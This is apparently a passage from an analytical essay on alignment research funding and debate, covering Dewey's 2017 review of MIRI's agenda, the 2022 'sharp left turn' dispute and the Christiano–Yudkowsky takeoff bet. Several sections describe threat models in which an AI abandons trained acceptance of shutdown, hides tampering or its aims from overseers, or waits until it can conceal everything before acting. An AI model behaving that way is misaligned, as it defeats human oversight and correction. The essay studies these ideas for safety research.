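Dewey accepted many of MIRI's assumptions. He agreed that advanced AI would probably have a huge impact, that people might lose the ability to intervene, and that existing ideal theories, such as AIXI, were unsatisfying. AIXI is a mathematical model of a perfect agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, and it could never run on a real computer. He agreed only partly about design mistakes, accepting that some plausible kinds would be catastrophic. He also agreed that everyone should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description of how it works that gave them confidence in it. He mainly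 doubted whether MIRI's kind of theory would ever supply such a description.

Soares, replying under the write-up, called it a decent summary but softened the claim about minor mistakes. He expected any large program to contain trivial flaws, and compared the dangerous ones to a small decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. He thought the most likely result of a serious flaw was that the system wouldn't work. Another was that a careful team would see that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in any reasonable time. This account is more believable than one in which any slip ends in disaster, but it also gives developers more of the warning that Dewey was relying on.

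### What each percentage is conditional on

Dewey gave four credences, and people who quote the 10% usually leave out its conditions.

| Credence | Claim | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | The agenda produces a description of reasoning that people can productively apply to advanced AI | None stated |
| 20% | The agenda significantly helps researchers build aligned AI around the time that advanced AI becomes possible | The agenda reaches a high level of maturity, and relatively little other alignment research takes place |
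| 75% | Other research, especially on systems that learn to reason from humans, is more promising | None stated |
| 10% | The agenda significantly helps, as in the 20% estimate | The agenda reaches a high level of maturity, and a reasonable amount of other alignment research takes place |

He put question marks after the 25% and the 75%, and called the 10% the figure that mattered for decisions.

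Dewey gave a 25% chance that the theory would apply and a 20% chance that it would help significantly. If the theory can help only when it applies, these figures imply an 80% chance that it would help significantly given that it applied. So Dewey's doubts were almost entirely about whether the theory would fit the systems people build.

The step from 20% to 10% is harder to follow. Multiplying 20% by the 25% chance that other research is *not* more promising gives 5%. 10% makes sense if the two doubts are linked, with methods suited to today's AI doing worse in the futures where MIRI's theory applies. But Dewey didn't show this step, so he may just have been rounding.

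The 20% and the 10% are conditional on the agenda reaching maturity, so in the formula p × q × v, Dewey was estimating p and not q. None of the four numbers is an estimate of MIRI's ability. A funder who gave MIRI a one-in-five chance of getting the agenda to maturity would put the chance of significant help at 2%.

### Would the theory apply?

Dewey found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. The nearest precedent, AIXI, did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. He also suspected that practical approximations would lose most of the properties that made the axioms attractive. Describing a neural network as an approximation of some ideal reasoner, even if possible, might not help anyone see how the network works or could fail.

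Much of his remaining credence came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017, and he did not know how to get much evidence about that case. If advanced AI did resemble the systems of that time, he said, attempts to apply such descriptions to those systems would be very informative and were the most likely way for his credence to rise.

Soares disputed the choice of AIXI as the precedent. He said it had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. He offered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of useful basic theory, and expected a good account of reasoning under logical uncertainty to help the way Bayesian justifications already help in machine learning. Someone who starts from Bayes will expect far more from MIRI's theory than someone who starts from AIXI. But Soares picked his examples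 from theories that succeeded, and none of them is a complete description of an agent. They are better evidence that basic theory can be useful than that AI safety requires this particular theory.

Part of the trouble is that people defended the agenda on several different grounds. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four of them:

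- **Incidental utility:** the research sheds some light on topics relevant to safety, whether or not it is the most important work to do.
- **Deconfusion:** researchers must become less confused about agency before they can align advanced AI, even if no exact theory results.
- **Precise specification:** the research will yield a theory exact enough for people to build at least one aligned system from the ground up.
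- **Prediction:** the research will yield a theory exact enough to predict roughly how any AI system will behave, however its developers built it.

Dewey's 25% estimate concerns something like precise specification or prediction, since he was asking about complete axiomatic descriptions. Soares's reply concerns something closer to deconfusion. A person could reasonably assign 25% to one of these and 60% to another without changing their mind. Dewey partly recognized this distinction. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, and he thought MIRI's work on logical uncertainty might also inspire researchers, but he considered that a much weaker case than the one MIRI was making. Rice and Manheim likewise note that incidental utility is easier to defend but gives a funder no reason to prefer this agenda to another.

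### Can opinions count as evidence about a premise?

Dewey's other main reason for doubt was that fewer AI researchers strongly advocated for the agenda than he would expect if it were very promising. His largest piece of evidence was the opinion of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, whom he knew well and considered among the best-qualified outsiders to judge the work.

Dewey took seriously the possibility that researchers were merely put off by MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual style of writing, but he had two replies. First, the 2016 reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and in several cases some of them had found the work novel and impressive, which suggests they had not dismissed it out of hand. Second, researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to specify human values and how to build a system that accepts correction,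 so MIRI's reputation cannot be the whole explanation.

This comparison addresses the concern about social awkwardness better than the concern about shared assumptions. The topics that caught on are easier to study with machine learning, and a commenter pointed out that all four advisers either had a machine learning background or favoured a machine learning approach to alignment. If the advisers were unimpressed because they expected future AI to look like present AI, their agreement adds little evidence for that expectation.

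Suppose a reviewer has a 50% chance of being unimpressed by a promising agenda and an 80% chance of being unimpressed by an unpromising one. A funder who starts at even odds and hears from four independent reviewers, all unimpressed, should fall to about 13%. If the four share a worldview so completely that they amount to one opinion, the funder should fall only to about 38%. And if their worldview would have left them unimpressed whether or not the agenda was promising, the funder has learned nothing. (All these probabilities are invented.)

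The advisers were probably between the first two cases. One reply to the commenter pointed out that Christiano had worked on MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning, and that it was hard to think of anyone outside MIRI who knew the work better. Someone who has worked under both sets of assumptions is a more useful judge than someone who has only held one. The commenter then listed about eight other people outside MIRI who knew the work. Three of them had since joined MIRI, which illustrates how hard it is to find a judge who knows an agenda thoroughly and isn't already committed to it.

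AI researchers would probably notice if a theory helped with the systems they work on, so their indifference is decent evidence that MIRI's agenda does not apply to AI like today's. It is much weaker evidence about AI built in some other way, and much of Dewey's remaining credence came from that possibility.

Dewey interpreted a similar shortage of advocates differently for MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He was pretty sure this work was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet it too had fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication because a very small number of philosophers had seriously evaluated the work and thought well of it, and he knew of no good objections. He gave his own opinion so little weight that he would have discarded it if those two considerations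 had gone the other way.

Despite the apparent inconsistency, Dewey was following a sound rule that a few careful readers should outweigh many people who have not looked. Nobody comparable had vouched for the rest of the agenda by July 2017. But he applied the rule poorly, because the careful readers of the rest of the agenda were mostly his advisers, who shared a view about what AI would be like. The anonymous expert who praised logical induction later that year came closer to the independent reader he lacked, though only for one result.

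Dewey weighed the advisers' doubts against MIRI's own optimism. He considered MIRI's researchers thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record in thinking about existential risk, and said it would be wrong to assign a very low probability, such as 1%, to their being closer to the truth than he was. MIRI was writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when few others paid it much attention. But seeing a danger early is a different skill from knowing which mathematics will avert it. MIRI's staff also share a worldview at least as much as the advisers did, so if shared assumptions weaken the advisers' doubts as evidence, they weaken MIRI's optimism as evidence too.

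### The rival approach

The fall from 20% to 10% depends on research that Dewey called "learning to reason from humans", which he based heavily on Christiano's writing. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, so a very harmful decision would need a chain of steps that people had endorsed. The system would also check in with people in unfamiliar situations. Christiano argued that it would not need a perfect model of human values, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would disapprove of being killed.

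Dewey thought this fitted existing AI research well. He also expected that if a lack of MIRI-style theory left developers exposed, some informative failures would appear early enough to go back to the theory. This expectation again relies on the continuity premise, and he admitted that some failures might appear only in very capable systems.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these debates, worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because it had received less scrutiny, with at most a tenth as much online discussion. Dai later added that each critic might find one objection and think it manageable, without knowing how many other objections there were.

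Christiano agreed with the basic point but said his proposals were easier to attack because they were more concrete, since he was already writing code. He also argued that MIRI would face many of the same problems. In his view, the ideal reasoners MIRI studies have reliability problems much like those of machine learning systems, and MIRI's account of what it means to extrapolate human values had escaped some criticisms only because it was vague. Dewey agreed that Dai's complaint had some merit, but he found the arguments for Christiano's approach more solid, even though Christiano was nearly alone in making them. He had struggled to get beyond the basic case for MIRI's approach.

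An argument that one person can state clearly is easier to believe, but it may be clear because nobody has yet made its author complicate it. Dai's objection was a good reason to trust the 75% less, but it could have only a limited effect on the final number. Even if Christiano's approach and everything like it had turned out worthless, Dewey's credence would only have gone back up to 20%.

### Why 10% was enough for some funding

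The philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means thinking it worth further work. Laurie Anne Whitt, in *Theory Pursuit* (published online 2023), gives the example of nineteenth-century chemists who spent years developing Dalton's atomic theory while declining to accept it. In these terms, Dewey did not accept MIRI's premises, but he only had to decide whether they were worth pursuing, and how far.

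Laudan's own test for pursuit would not have helped MIRI much. According to von Eckardt's summary in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it solves problems at a higher rate than its rivals. Open Philanthropy had just found MIRI's progress to be limited, and a young agenda has little record to measure. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) propose weighing what researchers might learn from an idea, and how likely they are to learn it, against the resources the work would take. They also think pluralism makes more sense when choosing which ideas to pursue than when choosing which to accept, because two rival ideas can both be worth developing even if at most one is true.

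Dewey thought most of the value of Open Philanthropy's safety grants came from bringing capable people into the field, and that MIRI's agenda was bad at this because few AI researchers liked it. In its favour, he thought other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, and that MIRI could use more money immediately, whereas most safety projects also needed a lot of staff time.

Extra people can add more expected success to a neglected agenda than to a crowded one, even if the neglected agenda is less likely to matter. Suppose ten more people would raise the chance of bringing a neglected agenda to maturity by 5 percentage points, but a crowded one by only 0.5. If the neglected agenda has a 10% chance of mattering and the crowded one 75%, they add 0.5 points of expected success to the neglected agenda and about 0.4 to the crowded one. These figures are invented too, and the result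 would reverse if the crowded agenda were slightly less crowded.

Dewey wanted enough of this research to continue that people could find out whether he was wrong. This required gathering evidence about whether the theory applied to advanced AI, and giving other AI researchers a chance to come across it and be convinced. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about funding its growth. One commenter suspected that he would have said the same if MIRI had been half or twice the size, and argued that a 10% chance of being instrumental in saving the world called for as many researchers as were available. The objection is fair, because the write-up doesn't connect the 10% to a particular number of staff.

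Krakovna (2017) made a related argument the following month in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. Nobody knows what advanced AI will look like, so she wanted different teams to work from different assumptions, making it more likely that at least some of the assumptions would be right. MIRI expected less similarity between present and future AI than industry researchers did, and it studied a single unified agent, while others imagined systems made of many parts. Krakovna called MIRI's research somewhat controversial, but "quite useful in terms of covering the space of possible assumptions".

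A grantmaker still has to evaluate premises under this approach, because Krakovna's space contains only *reasonable* assumptions, and a foolish agenda can also be unique. But the standard is lower, since premises need only be plausible and underexplored. Krakovna also mentions filtering proposals for quality and then choosing grants by lottery. This would keep the funder's worldview from influencing which of the remaining proposals won, but it would also prevent the funder from using anything it knew about which premises were more likely to be true.

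### What hindsight can show

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, reopened the argument in 2026. Ngo had been fairly dismissive of agent foundations for about five years before taking it up, and now considers it the only part of alignment that consistently aims at deep scientific progress. Ngo accuses Open Philanthropy of following prestige. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times what it gave MIRI. Ngo says Dewey was deferring to the research taste of people who did not yet take the risk from AI seriously.

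The accusation is only partly fair. The opinions that most influenced Dewey came from his advisers, who he thought understood why alignment mattered. The accusation applies better to his point about attracting people to the field, where the tastes of ordinary AI researchers did count against MIRI. Dewey therefore marked the agenda down twice for being unpopular, first because he took this as evidence that it would not work and then because it meant funding the agenda would recruit few people. Each use is defensible, but together they give a lot of weight to opinions that may have come from one worldview.

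In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) concedes that events have vindicated the prediction behind prosaic alignment, since AI has come much closer to human-level generality without any fundamentally new discovery about intelligence. But Ngo separates that prediction from the research strategy that went with it. Even if developers build an AI without understanding intelligence, researchers might later use such an understanding to align it.

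That is possible, but it requires a theory that does more. A theory for building one safe system from scratch only has to describe that system, while a theory for aligning other people's existing neural networks has to yield useful conclusions about systems designed without it. The second task is close to what Rice and Manheim call prediction, the most demanding of their four cases.

One commenter replied that not much seemed to have come out of agent foundations. An early contributor to the field called it extremely enjoyable mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems now in development. Someone else doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. Those examples show that messy subjects sometimes turn out to have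 simple theories, but not how often, and Ngo acknowledged that some fields have stayed messy. Dai questioned MIRI's judgement, arguing that more money in 2016 would have gone towards a plan for a small team to build advanced AI. Ngo replied that the plan's first step was to solve agent foundations, so it would have failed harmlessly.

The thin results neither confirm nor refute Dewey's 10%, because it was conditional on the agenda reaching maturity, which has not happened. They are better evidence about q, the chance that researchers would bring the agenda to maturity, but they are still ambiguous, because a major funder chose not to expand the field and it might have produced more with more people. However, Dewey reported that, as far as he knew, MIRI's staff did not think they were too few to make steady progress.

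We now know more about the kind of AI that developers would build. Suppose Dewey's 25% came from giving even odds that advanced AI would resemble the systems of 2017, with a 10% chance that the theory would apply if it did and a 40% chance if it did not. Someone who now thinks the resemblance has held should lower the 25% to about 10%, and the final figure along with it. The original estimate would still not be a mistake, since Dewey had already allowed for this outcome.

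Dewey's preference for learning from humans has held up in one respect. Training on human feedback became standard in building AI systems, as he might have expected, since the method suited existing research. People still dispute whether it can do the rest of what he hoped. Ngo argues that the engineering soon drifted from the theory meant to justify it. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that Christiano's proposal for combining many safe systems into a more capable one obscures the hard part, which is how those systems interact.

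The test Dewey proposed in 2017 can still be run, and it is easier now that far more capable systems exist. If someone used agent foundations to predict or fix a fault in a working neural network, that would be evidence for the premise, and even a sceptic could check it.

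## The 2022 dispute between Soares, Christiano and Wentworth

Dewey could name a test that a sceptic would accept. Five years later, Soares and Christiano argued in public about which alignment research deserved attention, and John Wentworth joined in, but they could not even agree on what a useful argument would look like. Christiano was then leading theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Wentworth was studying natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will tend to form many of the same concepts. All three worked mostly on theory and took the danger from advanced AI seriously, so they had much more in common than MIRI and its 2016 reviewers had.

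### The sharp left turn

Soares's premise is that at some point an AI system's capabilities will start to generalise far beyond its training but its alignment will not, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects some team to build a system that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. The system would probably not need training on its most dangerous feats, just as humans reached the Moon without being naturally selected for rocket engineering.

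His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an animal's genes spread through its own offspring and its relatives'. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both habits helped spread their genes. When humans became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal. They kept pursuing food and sex for pleasure, and invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

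The mechanism Soares proposes is that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, because the same simple logic underlies them all. Systems will therefore come to reason in similar ways as they become more capable, whatever they were trained on. Nothing comparable pulls their goals towards those of their developers. Most goals also give a capable system a reason to stay switched on, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown will tend not to last.

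He imagines a company that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI pursues the objectives it is given in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. After the turn, the AI's training in judging risks still works, but its training to accept shutdown does not.

This is close to a denial of continuity, the subject of a separate forecasting bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Soares said he was summarising his point "instead of arguing for it". One commenter thought evolution was the wrong analogy, because it shaped how people learn and did so only once. The commenter thought AI training was more like upbringing, through which billions of people have each acquired their values, and that someone who grows up loving dogs would probably not wipe them out on becoming very powerful. Another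 commenter replied that people behave differently outside the surroundings that formed them. Neither analogy is close enough to AI training to settle the matter.

The premise is also hard to test. Soares said in advance that he would not count a model's skill at moral questions as evidence that alignment was easy. He expected models to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, which would give people a false sense of security. The improvements that later encouraged Leike therefore fit Soares's premise about as well as they fit its opposite. Soares admitted this was inconvenient, because his doubters would probably keep doubting until it was too late. He could imagine changing his mind if systems passed certain levels of capability without a turn, but he could not specify the levels and hoped to recognise them when he saw them.

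### Setting aside a dozen agendas

In July 2022, Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, asked whether each of the field's main proposals would help an AI stay aligned through the turn. He wrote most of the post as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers. A footnote sorts the proposals roughly as follows:

| Soares's assessment | Proposals |
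|---|---|
| Attacks part of the problem | About three lines of research supported by MIRI |
| Might help if it succeeds far better than he expects | Natural abstractions, and perhaps very ambitious interpretability |
| Might add a little safety if other research solves the problem | Current interpretability, and Stuart Armstrong's work on extending an AI's concepts to new situations |
| Assumes the problem away or tries to avoid it | At least nine, including truthful AI, eliciting latent knowledge, and political agreements between AI developers |

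Soares thought the roughly one dozen proposals in the last two rows accounted for most of the field's working hours. He considered alignment a fairly normal scientific problem, but he was pessimistic because hardly anyone was working on the part he expected to be fatal.

Soares imagines Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the researchers behind the truthful AI proposal, suggesting that people could ask a truthful AI whether it was plotting against them. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a system pointed at *any* goal through the sharp left turn. He argues that even making as much diamond as possible would be too hard a goal to instil, though diamond is only carbon atoms in a known arrangement. He considers truth a harder target because it depends on what the listener understands and on what counts as manipulation.

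Soares is objecting to the choice of problem, and he doesn't discuss whether the research on truthfulness was careful or its conclusions sound. But he draws a conclusion about the researcher, whom he describes as "just failing to engage with this hard problem". Cotton-Barratt answered that the work was never meant to solve the hard part, but that it might leave society better prepared and attract people who would not otherwise have worked on alignment. Cotton-Barratt could not yet see the hard part clearly and feared that a premature attempt would miss it. Soares was therefore right that the work didn't address the hard part, but wrong to treat this as an oversight.

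The verdict on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is more technical. ELK is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including things its ordinary output would not reveal. For example, a model that predicts what a security camera will show might know that a thief has tampered with the camera, even though the predicted picture looks normal. ARC wanted to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about such things truthfully.

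Soares raised two objections. First, a system might gain many of its abilities through something other than gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors, much as humans acquired most of their technical knowledge through culture rather than genes. Developers who found a bad motive might then be unable to train it away in time. Second, the system might start to think in concepts that the reporter could not follow, just as someone who had learned to read the visual cortex of apes would struggle to read a human's thoughts about topology. If the reporter did keep up, it would also be a very capable system, and developers would have to keep the reporter honest through the turn.

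Soares concluded that ELK was "assuming its way clean out of reality". He had explicitly set aside whether the method was practical, so this too is mainly a judgment about the choice of problem. His second objection is less purely about that choice, because it predicts that ARC will fail at something it is trying to do, which lowers q as well as p in the formula. It still doesn't identify a mistake in ARC's work.

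Soares judged natural abstractions more favorably, though he did not believe its key hypothesis or expect it to succeed. He welcomed it because success "by its own lights" would solve a large part of the problem, and he preferred work on the right problem even if it was less likely to succeed.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied at length under the post. He thought progress would come from finding the hardest difficulties that people can state concretely, working on those, and learning general lessons from them. Soares seemed to him to be relying on a rough intuition about where the hard part lay, one that had had little contact with experiment or formal reasoning and was probably too imprecise to guide what people work on. Christiano thought that describing capabilities as something a system slides into would become useful only once someone explained what this looked like and why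 particular alignment methods would fail there.

ARC's own routine shows what he had in mind. Its researchers write down a specific way in which an AI might reason well in situations unlike its training. It might have an accurate model of cause and effect, follow longer chains of valid logic, or keep learning by trial and error after release. Then they ask whether a proposed alignment method would keep up, and any gap goes on their list of problems. Christiano treated Soares's first objection the same way, by listing sources of ability other than gradient descent:

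- **Internal search:** the model might look through many hypotheses or plans for itself. Training would then have to produce an aligned search, which would have to be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one.
- **Internal selection:** patterns of thought that are good at gaining influence might come to dominate the model's behaviour without anything having chosen them. Christiano found this trickier. One possible answer was to run a deliberate search powerful enough to make the accidental one irrelevant.
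- **Better ways of thinking:** the model might choose how to think, or design new algorithms. Christiano hoped that a model that was aligned up to then would try to stay aligned, and would treat new dangers as problems to solve.

He saw real problems here but nothing that ruled out ARC's approach, and he asked for harder examples. For the third case, he used the evolution analogy to argue the opposite, saying that if humans had cared about spreading human DNA, they would have steered their culture towards doing so.

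Christiano's reply is a good answer to someone who thinks new abilities must break alignment, but a weaker one to Soares, who argued that our ancestors never cared about spreading their genes and only behaved as if they did. Christiano's hope depends on the earlier training having instilled the intended goal itself. But his reply gives them a definite question to argue about, which Soares's post did not.

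Christiano gave less weight to the second objection. ARC usually considers a single step of gradient descent and asks how to find a good reporter after the step, given a good one before it. Soares predicted that the reporter's abilities would "fall off a cliff", but did not say what kind of thinking the reporter would lose track of. Christiano thought this amounted to saying that ELK might be unsolvable.

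Christiano also wrote that it would not be crazy for Soares to find ARC's hopes for ELK too vague to be worth engaging with, which was much like his own reaction to Soares's arguments. Christiano had spent a long time around MIRI and suspected that he understood its position better than almost anyone outside it. Five years earlier, Dewey had also struggled to get a clear account of MIRI's reasoning. Since two patient readers had the same trouble, MIRI probably explained its reasoning badly, but the reasoning could still be correct.

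### Wentworth's case for ignoring most strategies

Wentworth defended Soares's way of working. He thought Christiano was assuming that stating the problem precisely was not the hard part. If it is the hard part, a researcher who works only on difficulties that people can already state will make very slow progress on it or none.

In his alternative, a researcher with experience of many strategies eventually notices similar trouble recurring across them. Even if the researcher can't define this bottleneck yet, they should treat the pattern as evidence and try to find a definition that covers many strategies at once. In the meantime, they are right to mostly ignore strategies that don't obviously address the bottleneck, and "maybe spot-check one once in a while", because otherwise people would waste a great deal of time on hopeless plans. Wentworth compared Christiano to someone who says we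 have no idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a full clinical trial has finished.

One commenter objected that a researcher could spend any amount of time trying to define a problem that does not exist. Wentworth replied that his method includes two checks against this. The researcher may never find a pattern, or may find one and then discover, while trying to make it precise, that it was an illusion. He argued that his method used strictly more evidence than Christiano's, and that Christiano's was therefore "straightforwardly suboptimal".

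Extra evidence helps only people who weigh it correctly, though, and the person who had the intuition also does both checks. Ignoring strategies also weakens the first check, because an ignored strategy can't provide a counterexample to the pattern. This makes the spot-checks important, but Wentworth mentions them only in passing.

Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant that someone should be able to give examples of a difficulty, show how it defeats particular approaches, and say where in a plan it would appear. They should also be willing to revise their picture if it did not appear there. He was not asking for the difficulty to be formalised. He agreed that a researcher who had watched many plausible strategies fail might look for a common cause.

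But Christiano didn't think the sharp left turn had come from this. The strategies people had proposed already failed for reasons that were easy to describe. A model might behave well in training and then pursue other aims later, or a debater might win by exploiting the weaknesses of human judges. Nobody had an example of a strategy that survived all such problems and then failed because of a sharp left turn. This is Christiano's best point, because he accepts most of Wentworth's rule and denies only that this case meets its condition.

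Wentworth had also warned that ARC's approach would overlook dangers nobody had thought of. Christiano answered with a comparison he admitted was unfair. He imagined a cryptographer looking for a better way to distribute encryption keys to prevent man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone secretly intercepts messages between two people who think they are communicating directly. A sceptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that worrying about known attacks distracts from unknown ones. Christiano thought that people who are good at security spend most of their time on particular attacks, and that any deeper pattern ought to be visible in particular cases.

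The comparison favours Christiano because cryptographers can learn from a long record of real attacks, while alignment researchers have no such record for systems more capable than people. But cryptographers also distrust an amateur's cipher before they have found the flaw in it, and they are usually right. Wentworth was defending this kind of judgement. Someone, apparently Wentworth, briefly answered Christiano that his reply was good and added, "I basically buy it."

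### Two disagreements, one harder to set aside

Part of the dispute is about whether the sharp left turn will happen, and people on both sides could set that question aside when they tried. Rohin Shah, whose views Soares had also caricatured, agreed that his preferred plans would probably not help much if the turn happened. Shah thought it unlikely and was trying to solve alignment in the scenarios he considered more probable. Ngo gave Soares's view a credence of perhaps 20%. A funder could use these answers directly, because they separate the chance of the turn from the usefulness of the work if it happens.

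The other part of the dispute is about what makes research good. A commenter suggested that Christiano wanted concrete problems while Soares and Yudkowsky wanted concrete solutions. Christiano disagreed. He thought they were vague about everything, and guessed that they would call him concrete about the parts that didn't matter and say he kept pushing the difficulty into the parts where he was still vague. On his account, both sides can judge the same work by how concrete it is and reach different verdicts.

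This makes conditional evaluation harder. Open Philanthropy could ask its advisers to assume that an obstacle was real and then say how much progress a paper had made, because the advisers had some shared idea of progress. Suppose one researcher spends a year finding six ways in which a method could fail and fixing four of them. Another spends the year on three definitions of "optimisation" and finds a reason to reject each. The first made more progress by Christiano's standard, but the second could have made more by Wentworth's, if the missing definition is the bottleneck and the six failures are unrelated to it. Assuming that the sharp left turn will happen doesn't settle which of them made more progress.

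Someone who disagrees about the premise can change p and keep the same q, but disagreement about the standard changes the estimate of q itself, because q depends on whether the researcher's past work looks like progress. Reviewers can still agree that a proof is faulty, but they have much less to agree on when the arguments are informal.

The standards overlap a little. Christiano wants researchers to revise their views when a difficulty doesn't appear where they expected it, and Wentworth relies on attempts at precision to expose false patterns. Both expect researchers to work in a way that lets them discover they are wrong. Soares's post does poorly by this measure because it describes the evidence that would change his mind only loosely.

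### When dismissal is reasonable

If the sharp left turn is coming, excellent work that ignores it may achieve very little. An evaluator who is sure it is coming can decline to fund such work without reading it closely. How sure they need to be depends on what else they could fund.

Suppose one strong researcher has a 20% chance of success at work that matters only if there is no turn, and another has a 1% chance of success at work that matters only if there is one. An evaluator who is 90% sure of the turn should value the first at 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, and the second at 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%, so the first is still the better choice. The order reverses once the evaluator is about 95% sure. These numbers are invented, and they ignore how many people already work on each problem, which was a large part of Soares's complaint. But the first researcher's chance of success is 20% throughout, so the decision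 to dismiss the work is not evidence about the researcher's skill.

Soares describes a similar separation in MIRI's funding. He says MIRI funded, or offered to fund, nearly every researcher he knew of whose work would help with the problem if it succeeded and who was doing "novel, nontrivial work". Only the second condition is about execution. Researchers who failed the first would not have qualified however well they executed, so outsiders can't judge their ability from the lack of an offer.

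Quick dismissals also tend to get the details wrong. Soares warned readers that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals, and he had shown only a few of the dialogues to the people in them because waiting for replies took too long. Several of those people objected. Armstrong said that Soares had concentrated on a minor part of the work, having an AI ask people about ambiguous cases. Wentworth, whom Soares had praised, said that he had never spent much time on the project Soares described as his main one. Someone who worked on ELK replied that it was not intended to deal with the sharp left turn, though another commenter thought the turn was relevant to it.

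Few of these corrections would have changed Soares's opinion of the work's aims, and Cotton-Barratt's correction confirmed it. A rough reading may be enough to decide which problems are neglected, but it is a poor basis for judging the people working on them.

### What each side conceded

Soares called everyone whose plans he criticised "highly commendable, laudable, and virtuous". This praises their motives and effort but gives little indication of how good they are at research. He was more direct about his own ability. After trying and failing for a few years to solve the problem himself, he wrote, "Turns out I wasn't all that good at it." By his own account, he had chosen the right problem but done badly at it.

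Christiano guessed that Soares was doing informally what ARC did on paper, and had made a mistake because the subject is hard. But he could not really tell, because Soares reasoned in private and published only the resulting intuitions. This is a fair reason to withhold judgement about someone's ability, and it shows what a researcher loses by not publishing the steps. Wentworth labelled his own summaries of Christiano uncharitable and asked whether he was missing something. His harshest remarks concerned Christiano's method, not his competence.

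Soares has kept his main conclusion, but the argument he makes for it in his 2025 book with Yudkowsky depends less on a sudden turn. That argument, about "before" and "after", applies even if capabilities grow smoothly. It is also easier to discuss in Christiano's terms, because a critic can ask which methods that work "before" would fail "after", and why.

Hubinger, one of the researchers Soares set aside in 2022, has since made a similar point about current evidence. Soares had understood Hubinger to be relying on capabilities and alignment staying coupled, as they seemed to be in the systems of the time. In 2025, Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that if developers only had to train away misbehaviour they could easily detect, alignment would be somewhere between trivial and as hard as building the steam engine, and failing at it would be particularly embarrassing.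 Hubinger worries about the problems that would remain, and someone who rejects the sharp left turn can share that worry.

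## The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on continuous progress

The year before his exchange with Soares, Christiano had a similar argument with Yudkowsky and tried to turn it into a bet. The two debated the continuity premise in chatrooms between September and November 2021, and MIRI published the logs almost unedited. They eventually settled on a bet about a mathematics contest for school students. Yudkowsky won the bet in 2025, but the contest was only loosely connected to continuity.

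### Soft and hard takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected a soft takeoff. According to MIRI's summary, he thought developers essentially already had the technology for general AI, in language models such as GPT-3, and would scale it up over the coming decades with steadily growing effects. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff. He thought nobody yet knew how to build general AI, and that once somebody worked it out, the AI would very quickly gain abilities that could save or destroy the world.

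Christiano's main argument was that heavy investment leaves few easy leaps. A well-funded team can leap ahead on a problem that few people have spent money on, and he thought this explained why DeepMind's Go program had beaten earlier ones so suddenly. But he expected companies to have spent trillions of dollars on AI by the time it could transform the economy. He expected AI to first double the whole field's rate of progress, then perhaps double it again six months later, and again three months after that. World output would double over some four-year period before it doubled in a single year.

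Yudkowsky denied that smooth progress in a technology produces smooth progress in its effects. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brains as humans but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. A nuclear pile does very little just below the critical point but undergoes a runaway reaction just above it. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. He also expected regulation to keep early AI from adding much to economic growth, so the growth figures might look normal until the end.

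### Why they struggled to find a bet

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky forecast strange events only at the end, so Christiano could not tell what would be inconsistent with Yudkowsky's model. Yudkowsky more or less agreed. His confident claims were about AI well past its early, turbulent stage, and he had no strong views about the next few years.

Past progress in AI didn't settle the disagreement, because Christiano and Yudkowsky interpreted it differently. Yudkowsky thought that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was still too weak to be useful and would improve smoothly from there. They also couldn't agree on what to measure. When Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task was falling, Yudkowsky said this would be interesting to know but was not obviously relevant to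 anything important.

Yudkowsky named some events he thought likelier if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years or someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano did not expect the second of these before the danger from AI had arrived either. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet early unless the world was about to end, which would make the winnings worthless. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano did not, but Christiano reported in the post that they had found no clean disagreement of this kind that would resolve "before the end of days".

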